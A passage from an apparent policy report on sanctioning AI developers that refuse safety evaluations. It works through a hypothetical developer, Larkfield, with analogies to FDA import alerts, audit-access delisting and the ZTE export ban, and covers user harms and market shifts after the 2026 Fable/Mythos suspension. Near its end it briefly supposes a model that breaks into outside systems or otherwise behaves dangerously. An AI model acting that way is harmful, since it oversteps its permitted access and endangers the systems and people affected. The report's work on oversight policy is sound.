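| Conduct | Example from drug inspections | Equivalent for Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying | Leaving an inspector in a conference room without the documents needed | Sending test records only after Wren's successor is on sale |
| Denying or refusing | Rejecting every attempt to schedule a visit, or falsely claiming that the plant makes no drugs | Not answering the request, or falsely claiming that Wren is too small for the law to cover |
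| Limiting | Letting an inspector watch a process for an unreasonably short time | Offering one week with a customer's account |

A company can defend itself by giving a reasonable explanation. For example, it may keep an inspector out of a sterile room until the inspector puts on protective clothing, or ask for a later date if the plant runs only part of the year. An AI law could make the same allowance for a developer that needs a few days to set up a secure test environment. The FDA's list is more useful to companies than a general duty to cooperate, because a plant manager can check it before deciding what to tell an inspector.

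Refusing an inspection is also a crime, but American prosecutors have little power over a plant manager in another country, so the FDA acts at the border. In 2010 it created an import alert that lets it keep out any product made by a foreign firm that refuses inspection, according to BioSpace's *US FDA Published Brand New Import Alert Category* (2010). Officials can detain a shipment without examining it. A copy of the FDA's *Import Alert 99-32* (2019), which lists these firms, fills 137 printed pages, although it covers products of every kind, not only medicines.

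The FDA now has a separate alert for drug factories that refuse inspection, which it last updated in September 2026. It keeps other lists for factories that fell short of manufacturing standards and for drugs that did poorly in laboratory tests. A factory can therefore tell from the list it is on whether it has to admit inspectors or fix its production line.

Detention lasts until the FDA has been able to inspect the plant, according to *What happens if I refuse an FDA inspection*, a guide from Registrar Corp, a firm that advises exporters. The company can therefore begin to end the sanction by allowing the inspection. Even so, the FDA had to revise the alert in 2019, nine years after creating it, partly because the instructions for getting off the list were ambiguous. A suspended AI developer could lose much of its business while waiting for clearer instructions, so the suspension order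 should specify what access the developer must give evaluators to end the suspension.

Import bans can also leave patients without medicine, so the FDA sometimes makes exceptions. When it banned imports from Sun Pharma's factory in Halol, India, in December 2022, it exempted 14 products, subject to conditions. Because the factory had failed an inspection, the FDA knew what was wrong there and could judge whether the risk from a particular drug was worse than a shortage. It would have much less evidence about a factory it had never entered. Larkfield's evaluator would have the same difficulty if a hospital asked to keep using Wren.

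Exceptions also weaken the threat, because the maker of an essential drug can expect to get one. An AI authority could limit this problem by exempting only existing hospital customers, so Larkfield would still lose its other sales.

Drug inspectors check factories against established manufacturing standards, which AI evaluators lack. They can also stop products at a port, but a foreign API doesn't pass through one. Many medicines have several makers whose versions are interchangeable by design. Moving software from Wren to another company's model takes more work, so a ban of the same length may do more harm to an AI company's customers.

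### Companies whose auditors were out of reach

American regulators spent more than a decade trying to inspect the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. Congress had created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron scandal, to check the work of firms that audit listed companies. China would not let it examine audit files freely, citing its sovereignty and state secrets. The board had little leverage over the Chinese government, and the companies kept their listings.

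The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of December 2020 required the Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares in the United States if a foreign government's position kept the board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. Congress shortened the period to two years in December 2022. More than 150 companies were at risk, including the online retailer Alibaba.

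In August 2022 the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete files and interview staff. It sent more than 30 people to Hong Kong for nine weeks that autumn. In December it announced that it had obtained full access for the first time. This restarted the count of consecutive years without inspection that would lead to a US trading ban on the Chinese companies' shares.

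The inspectors examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG's mainland Chinese business and PwC's in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The companies stayed on the exchange because the Act's penalty applies only to a lack of access, while bad audits go through the board's ordinary disciplinary process. This may have made the agreement easier to reach, since Chinese officials could open the files without fearing that the contents would trigger the delistings they were trying to prevent.

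The threat had costs for investors even though no company reached the deadline. On 10 March 2022, after the commission named the first five companies at risk, an index of Chinese shares traded in the United States fell by about 10%, its worst day since 2008. Event studies estimate such losses by comparing share prices around an announcement with what the wider market would predict. That is difficult here because investors were also worried about China's treatment of its technology companies and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The fall is therefore better read as a sign of investors' nervousness than as a measure of the losses the Act caused.

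In August 2022, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including the oil company PetroChina, announced that they had chosen to give up their New York listings. They raised little money there and could rely on investors in Hong Kong and mainland China. An AI developer could likewise leave a country whose government wants to test its model if it has few customers there. The model would then be off that country's market but still untested.

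The Act pressured companies over a decision that mostly wasn't theirs. Alibaba could not order the Chinese government to release audit files, and Anthropic was in a similar position when the European Union wanted access to Mythos. But delisting is a milder sanction than API suspension. A delisted company can keep selling to its customers, though it loses a source of capital, whereas Larkfield would lose its revenue.

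### ZTE and its American suppliers

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, pleaded guilty in March 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran. It agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion. The Commerce Department also prepared an order denying ZTE access to American exports for seven years, but suspended it on condition that the company complied with the settlement.

ZTE then told the department that it had disciplined the employees involved, but it had paid almost all of them their full bonuses. The department activated the order on 15 April 2018, citing the false statements. ZTE was punished for breaking export rules and lying to the department, and had not refused an inspection. It resembles an AI developer that gives its evaluator false test records.

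The order restricted ZTE's suppliers, just as an order to disconnect Larkfield would restrict its cloud company. American firms could no longer sell ZTE the chips and software that went into its products. ZTE could keep working until its stock of parts ran short, and on 9 May, 24 days after the order, it announced that it had stopped its main operating activities. A developer that rents compute has no such stock, so its model would stop as soon as the provider disconnected the machines.

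The effects spread quickly to other companies. Telstra, an Australian phone company, stopped selling handsets that ZTE made for it. MTN, which runs mobile networks across Africa, had to make contingency plans because it depended on ZTE's equipment. Acacia Communications, an American supplier that had earned about 30% of its revenue from ZTE, lost around a third of its market value in a day. The department did not allow ZTE to maintain existing networks and phones until 2 July, 11 weeks after the order.

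By then the government was backing down. President Trump had written on 13 May that too many people in China were losing their jobs because of the order, and he wanted a trade deal with Beijing. In June ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and senior management, and accept American-chosen compliance monitors for ten years. The department lifted the order on 13 July, 89 days into a seven-year term. Many senators tried to restore it but failed.

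These terms were severe, and ZTE lost about 7 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) that year. The order gave the government great leverage, but its severity also made it hard to maintain. Other companies could conclude from the case that a large enough firm may be able to negotiate its way out with the president. They would have at least as much reason to doubt that a similar order against a leading American AI developer would last, because such a developer has far more American customers and investors than ZTE had.

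### Speed, certainty, reversibility and harm to others

The four sanctions differ most in who decides whether to apply them and what brings them to an end.

| Sanction | Speed | Who decides to apply it | What ends it | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence suspension | 23 days after arrest for Montrym; immediate in British Columbia | Nobody, once police report a refusal | A fixed period, 90 days in Montrym's case | Mainly people who depend on the driver |
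| Import alert | From the next shipment after listing | FDA officials | An inspection | Patients, if the drug is scarce |
| Delisting | Three years without access, later two | Nobody, once the board finds that it lacks access | Full access for inspectors | Investors |
| ZTE's denial order | Main operations stopped within 24 days | Commerce Department | A negotiated settlement | Phone networks and American suppliers |

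Fast suspension was useful only when officials could quickly establish the grounds for it. A police officer can report a refused breath test the same night, so a state can suspend the driver's license first and hear the driver afterwards. Courts ruled against British Columbia's version when it relied on a handheld device whose results drivers couldn't challenge. For an AI developer, most of the time should go into establishing the refusal, and the suspension should follow at once. A two-year waiting period like the one for auditors would be useless, since Wren would be obsolete before it ended.

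Certainty seems to have mattered at least as much. China resisted for years when the consequences were vague, and gave way within two years of facing an automatic deadline. The Act was not the only pressure on China, but nobody in Beijing could assume that a friendly official would waive the ban. ZTE's sanction was far harsher at first but lasted less than three months, because the president could lift it. A law for AI could likewise make suspension automatic once an independent body confirms a refusal. Officials would have less room to spare a favoured company or single out a disliked one, though they would still need discretion over which customers to exempt.

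The import alert and the delisting threat are the better models for a reversible sanction, because a company could escape either by allowing the inspection. Montrym no longer had that option after his first 20 minutes, and ZTE had to bargain over terms well beyond its original offence. Open-ended negotiation would be particularly dangerous in AI, where a government might use a suspension to demand favours unrelated to testing. If Larkfield grants the access named in the order, it should get its API back without having to replace its board or change its policy on military customers.

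Driving bans are the easiest of the four to impose because they do so little harm to anyone but the driver, which also makes them the hardest to compare with AI. Where others did suffer, governments looked for exceptions. The FDA exempted 14 of Sun Pharma's products when it imposed its ban, while phone networks that relied on ZTE waited 11 weeks for permission to get their equipment serviced. A hospital that runs on Wren could not wait that long, so the original order would have to include any exemption for it.

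## What happens to the people and businesses that use the model

When Larkfield closes Wren's API, the hospital software's next request fails, although the hospital has broken no rule. The harm to the hospital depends on how quickly the software company can connect another model and check its answers.

### From a failed request to a tested replacement

In June, programs that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5 started getting 404 errors, the standard web response when something can't be found. The message directed developers to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, according to aicentral in *Grounded*. Programs written to handle this could switch automatically, but others would have stopped working until somebody changed the model name in the code.

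A software firm that loses access to a model can switch its product to another in minutes, but the new model may respond incorrectly to instructions that programmers tuned for the old one, or answer in a format the software can't process. If the new model comes from another company, the firm also needs a new contract, and a hospital that uses the software may have to approve a new recipient of patient data.

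Testing takes longer. Suppose the software drafts discharge summaries from doctors' notes, and Wren makes a serious error in 2% of them. A substitute with a 3% error rate would make 50% more errors, but checking a few hundred summaries wouldn't reliably reveal the difference. The company would have to check about 3,800 summaries from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard. At five minutes a summary, checking the substitute's output alone would take clinicians more than 300 hours, or about four weeks for four clinicians each spending 20 hours a week on it.

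The company may have to repeat the work if the old model comes back. Fable 5 returned with a stricter filter, which passed more requests to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that runs coding tests, reported that Fable's debugging score had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed the filter, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. These results come from only one group, but they are a good reason not to assume that a restored model will work as it did before.

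### Who can switch easily

Most consumers can switch to another chatbot the same day, but they may lose saved conversations and ways of working they built up around one model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, argues that these may not carry over even to a model that can do the same tasks. It cites research by Banks, who found that some users of the companion app Soulmate AI saw its closure as a technical deletion and others as a death. Such distress is a good reason to warn users before cutting access, though it does little to justify keeping an untested model on sale.

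A software firm has to keep serving its own customers while it looks for a replacement model. It can switch fastest if it already buys through a marketplace that offers many companies' models through one API. Hospitals and public services switch more slowly because they have to test more carefully and often have to follow purchasing rules. In the meantime, their staff go back to doing the work by hand, if enough of them still know how.

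Security teams try to fix flaws before attackers exploit them, so even a short interruption can leave a flaw unrepaired for longer. Researchers who lose access to a model halfway through an experiment can't finish it on the same system, and if the model is restored with new filters, its results may not be comparable with the earlier ones.

### What the June withdrawal did to users

Nobody has published a count of the people who lost access in June. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", which seems to mean the number who could have used it. Mythos 5 had a much smaller audience. SC Media reported that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted security partners, had about 200 member organisations. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, based on the payments company's spending data, estimates that 43.5% of American businesses paid Anthropic in July,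 but only a minority of that spending went to Fable.

The best measurements are of programmers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) followed 297 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub who had used Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua examined their pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) and which Claude model had helped write each one.

| Period | Share of pull requests naming Fable 5 |
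|---|---|
| Fable on sale, 9–12 June | 82.3% |
| Suspension | 0.9% |
| After restoration, 2–15 July | 26.9% |

During the suspension, 74.6% of their pull requests named Opus 4.8. The developers kept up their pace, opening an average of 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable's release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable, and estimated that access to Fable raised the share of pull requests that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from -1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may well be zero.

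This is reassuring only for some users. Developers approved 95% of the sampled changes themselves, so acceptance shows that the developer was satisfied but is weak evidence of quality. Hua could identify the model in only about 1% of accepted Claude Code changes. Most importantly, these programmers had used Fable for three days and could switch to a slightly weaker model from the same company. Hua suspects that Opus 4.8 could already handle most of what they asked for. If the government had suspended all of Anthropic's models, the programmers would have had to change supplier.

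Hua cites one study of a complete loss of access. After Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, the overall output of experienced Italian programmers didn't change relative to that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. But AI wrote much less of the world's code then, so the result may no longer hold.

Traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, also changed only modestly. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), which used OpenRouter's public data, found that Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable's launch to 17.6% two weeks later. Anthropic's traffic fell by only about 5%, because the whole market was growing, and remained roughly a fifth higher than in the week before the launch. A Chinese developer released a cheap competing model during the suspension, so the ban can't explain the whole loss of share. OpenRouter's customers can also switch models more easily than most, so they are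 a poor guide to how hospitals or banks would respond.

Fable's use stayed low after it came back, but distrust was probably a minor reason. Anthropic at first let subscribers use only half of their weekly allowance on it, and planned to charge extra after 7 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the company later moved that date to 12 July. Ramp found that Fable made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in its first month back, and 11.4% of their spending on the company's models. Investors and analysts told the Financial Times that price and the adequacy of older models mattered more to customers than political uncertainty (Hammond, 2026, *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*). Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June but soon recovered, and its annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July.

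### Hospitals, security teams and allied governments

The evidence on public services is anecdotal. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the country had suddenly lost Fable 5. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, warned that hospitals, courts, energy providers and banks could lose such systems at any moment. Neither statement included any measure of harm to patients or the public. Few hospitals can have built anything essential on a model that had been on sale for three days, so we can infer little from the lack of reported harm about the effects of cutting off an established product like Wren.

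Security specialists complained loudest. SC Media reported that 126 of them, including at least 26 current or former heads of security, had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They argued that defenders needed the best tools to find flaws before attackers did. They also argued, as Anthropic had, that other models could do the same kind of code review. The second argument weakens the first, because a team that could get the same help elsewhere had lost less. Zack Korman, who co-founded a security start-up, said the letter contradicted itself and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos. Members of Glasswing probably lost the most, since Mythos had fewer safeguards than the alternatives.

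Foreign governments had little influence over the decision. The British prime minister's office asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The article lists NATO and the EU agency ENISA among the organisations that lost access to Mythos, although ENISA seems to have only been offered access by then. When the US government partly restored access to Mythos on 26 June, every organisation it approved was American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

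Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said it was never a good idea to have only one option. French, German and Finnish politicians called for European models. It is hard to tell how much of this will last, because the European Commission had already announced its plan to depend less on foreign technology on 3 June, before Fable existed as a product. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* found that trust between American and European security teams survived because of years of joint work.

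### A failed cloud service and two private cut-offs

Outages provide better evidence about services that people have used for years. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and the chat service Teams, failed for nearly a day in several countries. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) attributes the failure to a software bug, rerouted traffic and a temporary shortage of server capacity, which together disabled more than 80% of the servers in one network gateway. The British government confirmed disruption in the public and private sectors, but critical services continued.

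Many organisations can survive a day without an important supplier. During an outage, users expect the service to return, so they can wait and don't usually start moving to a competitor right away. If a sanction might suspend the service for months, waiting is the wrong choice, and a customer that doesn't know how long the suspension will last can't tell whether to pay for a move.

In June 2025, Anthropic gave the coding-tool company Windsurf less than a week's notice before withdrawing nearly all of the capacity Windsurf had bought for three Claude models. Windsurf had to find alternatives, but according to its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), other suppliers couldn't replace that capacity in time. The company removed free users' direct access to the models, let them pay Anthropic themselves, and cut the price of using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Decoder's *Anthropic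 slashes Claude 3.x access on Windsurf* (2025) reports that free-trial users lost direct access too.

Anthropic cut Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and also mentioned limited computing capacity. About six weeks later, the OpenAI deal had collapsed, another company had agreed to buy Windsurf, and all of Windsurf's paying users had direct access to the newer Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf survived because it already offered several models. Its free users, who had no contract to protect them, bore much of the disruption.

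Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, had less warning. The EU sanctioned it on 18 July 2025 because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49% of it, and Microsoft then stopped serving it. Staff lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for temporary email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025) reports Nayara's complaint that it had also lost access to its own data.

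The court in Delhi notified Microsoft of the case on 28 July, and Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025). Nayara had called the services critical when it sued. Once it had them back, it reported "no disruption to business continuity" in a statement quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*. Nayara had reason to emphasise the harm while suing and to play it down when reassuring its customers. It did cut refinery production around that time, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a lack of fuel storage and shipowners who wanted to end their contracts. The case suggests that a customer should be able to go to court itself, since the company that cut it off may settle quickly once it has to explain why.

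### Protecting users without rescuing the developer

The simplest protection for users is a wind-down period. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* summarises research on ordinary web APIs, which recommends that a provider first mark a service for removal, tell users what could replace it, and switch it off only later. The drawback for a sanction is that Larkfield would keep earning money during that period.

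Suppose Wren has 180 days left as a leading product and earns $100 million a day. Ninety days' notice would let Larkfield keep up to $9 billion of sales. It would still lose the other $9 billion, which is far more than the $610 million it expected to save by refusing. If Larkfield thought the suspension had even a 7% chance of going ahead, it would expect to lose money on average by refusing. The greater danger is that Larkfield uses the 90 days to make the suspension less likely. It could lobby politicians, organise its customers to complain, and sign new ones to long contracts. An authority can forbid new long contracts during the notice period, but it can't forbid lobbying.

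Exempting critical services protects the people who would suffer most from a cutoff, but it leaves an untested model in the places where its mistakes matter most. Many customers would also call themselves critical, so the hospital, not Larkfield, should have to apply, show that it has no tested replacement and give a date for moving. The exemption should cover only its existing use. The authority could also hold back any payment above the cost of running the service until Larkfield gives evaluators access. Larkfield would then make no profit from serving hospitals while it refuses, though they could still help it lobby.

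Keeping an older model available worked well in June, when Opus 4.8 took over most of Fable's programming work. But it also protected Anthropic, because customers who moved to Opus were still paying the same company. If an authority lets Larkfield sell Wren's predecessor, the move is nearly as easy for customers as it can be, but the authority loses much of its financial pressure on Larkfield. This is sensible if the predecessor has passed an evaluation and the authority mainly wants Wren off the market. If the authority wants to make Larkfield open Wren to testers, it could allow the older model only for existing customers and only for a fixed time.

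The authority gives up very little by allowing data export, since a few storage servers can provide it while the model is off. Nayara's complaint shows why an order should let customers retrieve their records. For Larkfield's customers, these would include conversation histories, saved instructions and the examples they used to customise Wren. A customised version of Wren is harder to move because it depends on weights that Larkfield won't hand over. The customer would have to train another model on the same examples and test it from the beginning.

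The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers the right to switch providers. Contracts can require no more than two months' notice. The old provider then normally has 30 days to help complete the move and must keep the service running meanwhile. If that is not technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data. From 12 January 2027, providers may not charge for switching.

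A model's API probably counts as such a service, though the Act doesn't mention AI models by name. The rules are written for customers who choose to leave while the old service still works, so they would help during a wind-down period but not after a sudden suspension. Customers could use the Act to get their data out, but they would still have to test the new model themselves, because the rules don't require it to answer as the old one did. An EU suspension order should state which of these duties continue, since otherwise Larkfield could claim that it has to obey two contradictory rules.

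Making the developer compensate its customers could strengthen the sanction. If 4,000 businesses each needed 100 hours of work to leave Wren, at $100 an hour, the total cost would be $40 million, less than half a day of Larkfield's sales in this example. Many contracts excuse a supplier that stops because of a government order, so the law would have to say that this excuse doesn't apply to a developer that could have avoided the order by granting access. A small developer might go bankrupt before paying, and customers who expected full compensation would have less reason to keep a backup. If a court later found the order unlawful, the government should pay instead. That would be fair, but Larkfield would know that it made officials more hesitant to suspend anyone.

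### A schedule for Larkfield

An authority can reduce the conflict between giving customers notice and putting pressure on Larkfield by starting with measures that hurt Larkfield and ending with those that hurt its users. In the schedule below, day 0 is the day the order takes effect, after the authority has proved the refusal at a hearing. Every existing customer gets a notice that day stating when its service will end.

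| Day | What stops | Who is hurt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Training of Wren's successor and any other large new run | Larkfield's researchers and investors |
| 14 | Releases of new models and new features | Customers who had planned to use them |
| 28 | New customers, and growth in existing accounts beyond a small margin | Start-ups that wanted Wren, firms that resell it, and Larkfield's sales staff |
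| 42 | Service to consumers and most businesses | Everyone who hasn't moved, and their own customers |
| 90 | Service to hospitals and other exempted users | Patients and the public, if a replacement isn't ready |

Stopping training first is effective because Larkfield could lose its place among the leading developers if it is delayed, while users notice nothing for months. The ban on releases should allow repairs to safeguards, since it could otherwise stop Larkfield from fixing a newly discovered jailbreak. At the third step, the margin lets a hospital use the model more during a busy week without letting Larkfield sell to new customers through old accounts.

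Six weeks is enough for the four weeks of testing in the earlier example, plus two weeks to find a supplier and adapt the software. It would be tight for a firm that has to customise a new model. Hospitals get until day 90 because they have to approve the new supplier before they can start testing.

The main weakness of this schedule is that it leaves Wren on sale, untested, for a long time. If the authority takes five weeks to establish the refusal, most users will keep the model for 77 days, or 43% of the six months in which it leads the market. A shorter schedule would reduce the public's exposure to an unknown risk but increase the harm that customers are certain to face. Six weeks seems defensible when the only evidence against Wren is Larkfield's refusal.

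If Larkfield halted the schedule by granting access and later withdrew that access, the schedule should resume where it stopped. Otherwise Larkfield could cooperate for a few days every month and never lose a customer.

The authority would need evidence of danger to stop existing service immediately. It would have grounds if, for example, criminals were using Wren to attack a power grid and Larkfield couldn't block them, or if Wren itself were breaking into outside systems. The authority should also ask whether the stop would deprive attackers of anything they couldn't get elsewhere. A stop over the June jailbreak would not, since several other models could do the same work. If Larkfield were merely deleting test records or moving Wren's weights abroad, the authority should have the cloud company freeze the files and block the transfer at once, which would stop the obstruction without disconnecting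 any customers.

Even in an emergency, the authority might be able to spare the hospital. Its software sends Wren doctors' notes and gets summaries back, so an outsider can't easily use it to plan an attack. If criminals are the danger, Larkfield could cut off all other access to the model and keep the hospital connected under close monitoring. If Wren itself is behaving dangerously, the hospital has to lose access too, and its staff will need an already practised procedure for writing the summaries by hand.

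## Who gains in the market when a developer is cut off

When the hospital's software company replaces Wren, another developer gains a customer. A long suspension would move thousands of customers this way, and some could go to the cloud company that carries out the order. The same order would do more damage to a developer that rents its compute than to one that owns it.

### Customers who leave and customers who return

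Anthropic lost few business customers while Fable 5 was unavailable. The share of American businesses paying the company rose by 1.4 percentage points in June 2026, to 42.4%, while OpenAI's fell to 39.5%, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026). Anthropic's share rose again in July. But Ramp counts the companies that pay a developer, not how much they spend, as The Decoder (2026) points out. A business that kept its Claude subscription but moved most of its work to OpenAI would still count as an Anthropic customer.

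Card spending moved much more. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), based on the payments company's card data, reports that Anthropic's share of Slash customers' AI spending rose from 48% in June to 68% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 30%. OpenAI seems to have won business during the suspension and then lost it, but the ban probably can't explain all of the gain. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) found that OpenAI's share jumped about 31 points over a 30-day period that began more than two weeks before the ban. A few large bills can also swing these figures from month to month.

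On the marketplace OpenRouter, the Chinese developer Z.ai gained the most. It released a new model, GLM-5.2, four days after the ban, at about a tenth of Fable's price. Z.ai's share of traffic rose from almost nothing to 6.7% in two weeks, while OpenAI's rose from 2.9% to 4.5% and Google's fell. *Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost. But Anthropic lost only 3.1 points, so more than half of GLM's gain came from other developers. Asplund (2026) reports in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* that Chinese open models had also been gaining on OpenRouter since March. The suspension may have helped Z.ai, but price and timing probably mattered more.

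Where customers go affects whether the sanction works. If they move from Wren to a model whose developer accepted an evaluation, the market rewards cooperation. If they move to a foreign model that nobody has evaluated, Larkfield loses money and the public is no better protected.

Customers who leave a developer can often return just as easily. Ramp's economist calls the cost of switching between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models minimal (*Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, 2026). Okta (2026), which manages companies' software log-ins, found that most of its large customers were using more than one AI platform by June. Smaller firms are less likely to have a second provider. Among the software companies and start-ups in Slash's data that spent meaningful amounts on either Anthropic or OpenAI, only 15% used both in July.

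The Pentagon shows how a large customer can leave more permanently. In June it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since their quarrel over military use, and that it would no longer rely on one supplier (Fortune, 2026). Officials told The Irish Times that it was still using Anthropic's most advanced models. The Pentagon chose to leave, but a company forced to leave Wren might also decide never again to give Larkfield all its business.

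Suppose a suspension costs Larkfield 60 days of sales at $100 million a day, and Larkfield then loses 10% of its sales for another year. The first loss is $6 billion and the second about $3.7 billion. Lifting the suspension doesn't undo the second loss, so an authority should count it when deciding how long a suspension needs to be.

### Suppliers that invest and compete

In *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and the partnerships of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The three cloud companies invested billions of dollars in the developers, which agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. All three investors also built their own models. Staff warned that such a company might limit the compute it offers to developers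 other than its partner. It might also use what it learned about its partner's technology, customers and finances to improve competing products.

The FTC staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law, and relied on company documents from before October 2024. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) calls the study's significance uncertain under the Trump administration. The study is still useful for understanding what a cloud company could lose if it has to disconnect a developer. One company noted internally that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity built for that partner or use it itself. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had the rights, staff, compute and data to carry on the work alone.

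A cloud company with a large investment in a developer can lose more from a suspension than it gains. Suppose it owns 10% of Larkfield, and a suspension reduces Larkfield's value by $20 billion. The cloud company loses $2 billion on its shares. Even if its own model captures a quarter of the $6 billion in sales that Larkfield loses, the company gains only $1.5 billion in revenue, before costs. It would therefore prefer to keep Larkfield running and might be reluctant to carry out the order. If it owned no shares in Larkfield, it would have the opposite incentive. An authority has to check whether cloud companies are too lenient with partners as well as whether they are too harsh with rivals.

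In Britain, Amazon and Microsoft each take up to about 40% of customer spending on cloud services, according to Morningstar's *Amazon, Microsoft harming UK competition in cloud computing*. A developer that distrusts one of them has few large alternatives. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded in July 2025 that competition in the market was not working well. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the CMA thought AI had affected cloud competition only a little so far, but expected this to change because cloud companies and model developers are closely integrated.

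The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended considering Amazon and Microsoft for "strategic market status", which would let the regulator impose binding rules on how they treat customers. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to pursue this for cloud infrastructure for now. It accepted promises from both companies to change the fees for moving data out of their clouds and to make their products work better with others. It also planned a separate investigation of Microsoft's business software (Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* (2026)). The law firm Macfarlanes (2026) expects the decision to raise questions about whether the CMA is under-using its new powers. The promises are not binding, and they don't cover how a cloud company divides scarce chips between its own AI lab and its customers.

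NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned investors in its share-listing documents that cloud suppliers could favour their own models in pricing, placement or access to capacity. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, so the warning doesn't show that any supplier has done this.

A competitor that supplies a developer's compute may be able to put pressure on it without a government order. Elon Musk's company SpaceX both competes with Anthropic and supplies it with compute. In May 2026 Musk publicly wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. The formal announcement of the deal didn't mention this condition, according to Fortune (2026). The programmer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harm. The Next Web's *Musk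 walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* reports that Musk later described the deal as a 180-day lease with a 90-day cancellation term after that.

### Amazon in June 2026

When Amazon reported the jailbreak that led to the June order, it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. It also supplied Anthropic's compute and developed rival models. Amazon stood to lose as an investor and supplier when Anthropic withdrew its best models while preparing to list its shares, but it could gain as a competitor. The known facts also fit an ordinary concern about security, since Amazon went to Anthropic first and was worried about other developers' models too. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, was one of several technology leaders who raised concerns with officials, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026).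 Amazon said governments often ask for its advice on security risks. Herrera and Nolan report that it is unclear whether Jassy expected export controls, and that Amazon stepped back from the later negotiations.

Whatever Amazon's motive, the government acted on a finding from a company with a financial interest in the result, and outsiders could not check its reasoning. The authority should not discourage such reports, since a cloud company may have the skill and access to find flaws that others miss. But it should require the company to disclose its interests, and then repeat the test on the accused model and its main competitors. Repeating the test in June would have shown officials at once that other models could do the same.

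Amazon didn't have to carry out the June order, because Anthropic closed its own service. If the government had ordered compute providers to cut Anthropic off, Amazon could have been both the source of the complaint and one of the companies carrying out the order.

### The advantage of owning the machines

Developers who own their compute can delay or evade an order more easily than those who rent it, and this changes which models get evaluated. When taking part in an evaluation is only a small burden, a developer gains by refusing if its chance of failing is higher than the chance that the government's sanction takes effect. Suppose the chance of an effective sanction is 90% for Larkfield, which rents, and 50% for an owner. If both have models with a 70% chance of failing, Larkfield does better to accept the evaluation and the owner does better to refuse it. The public would then learn about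 Larkfield's model but not about the owner's, which is just as risky.

Once the sanction takes effect, it also costs a developer that rents its chips more than one that owns them. An owner can use idle chips for other products, while a renter such as Larkfield may still owe rent on its chips. A large technology company can also fall back on income from advertising, shopping or office software.

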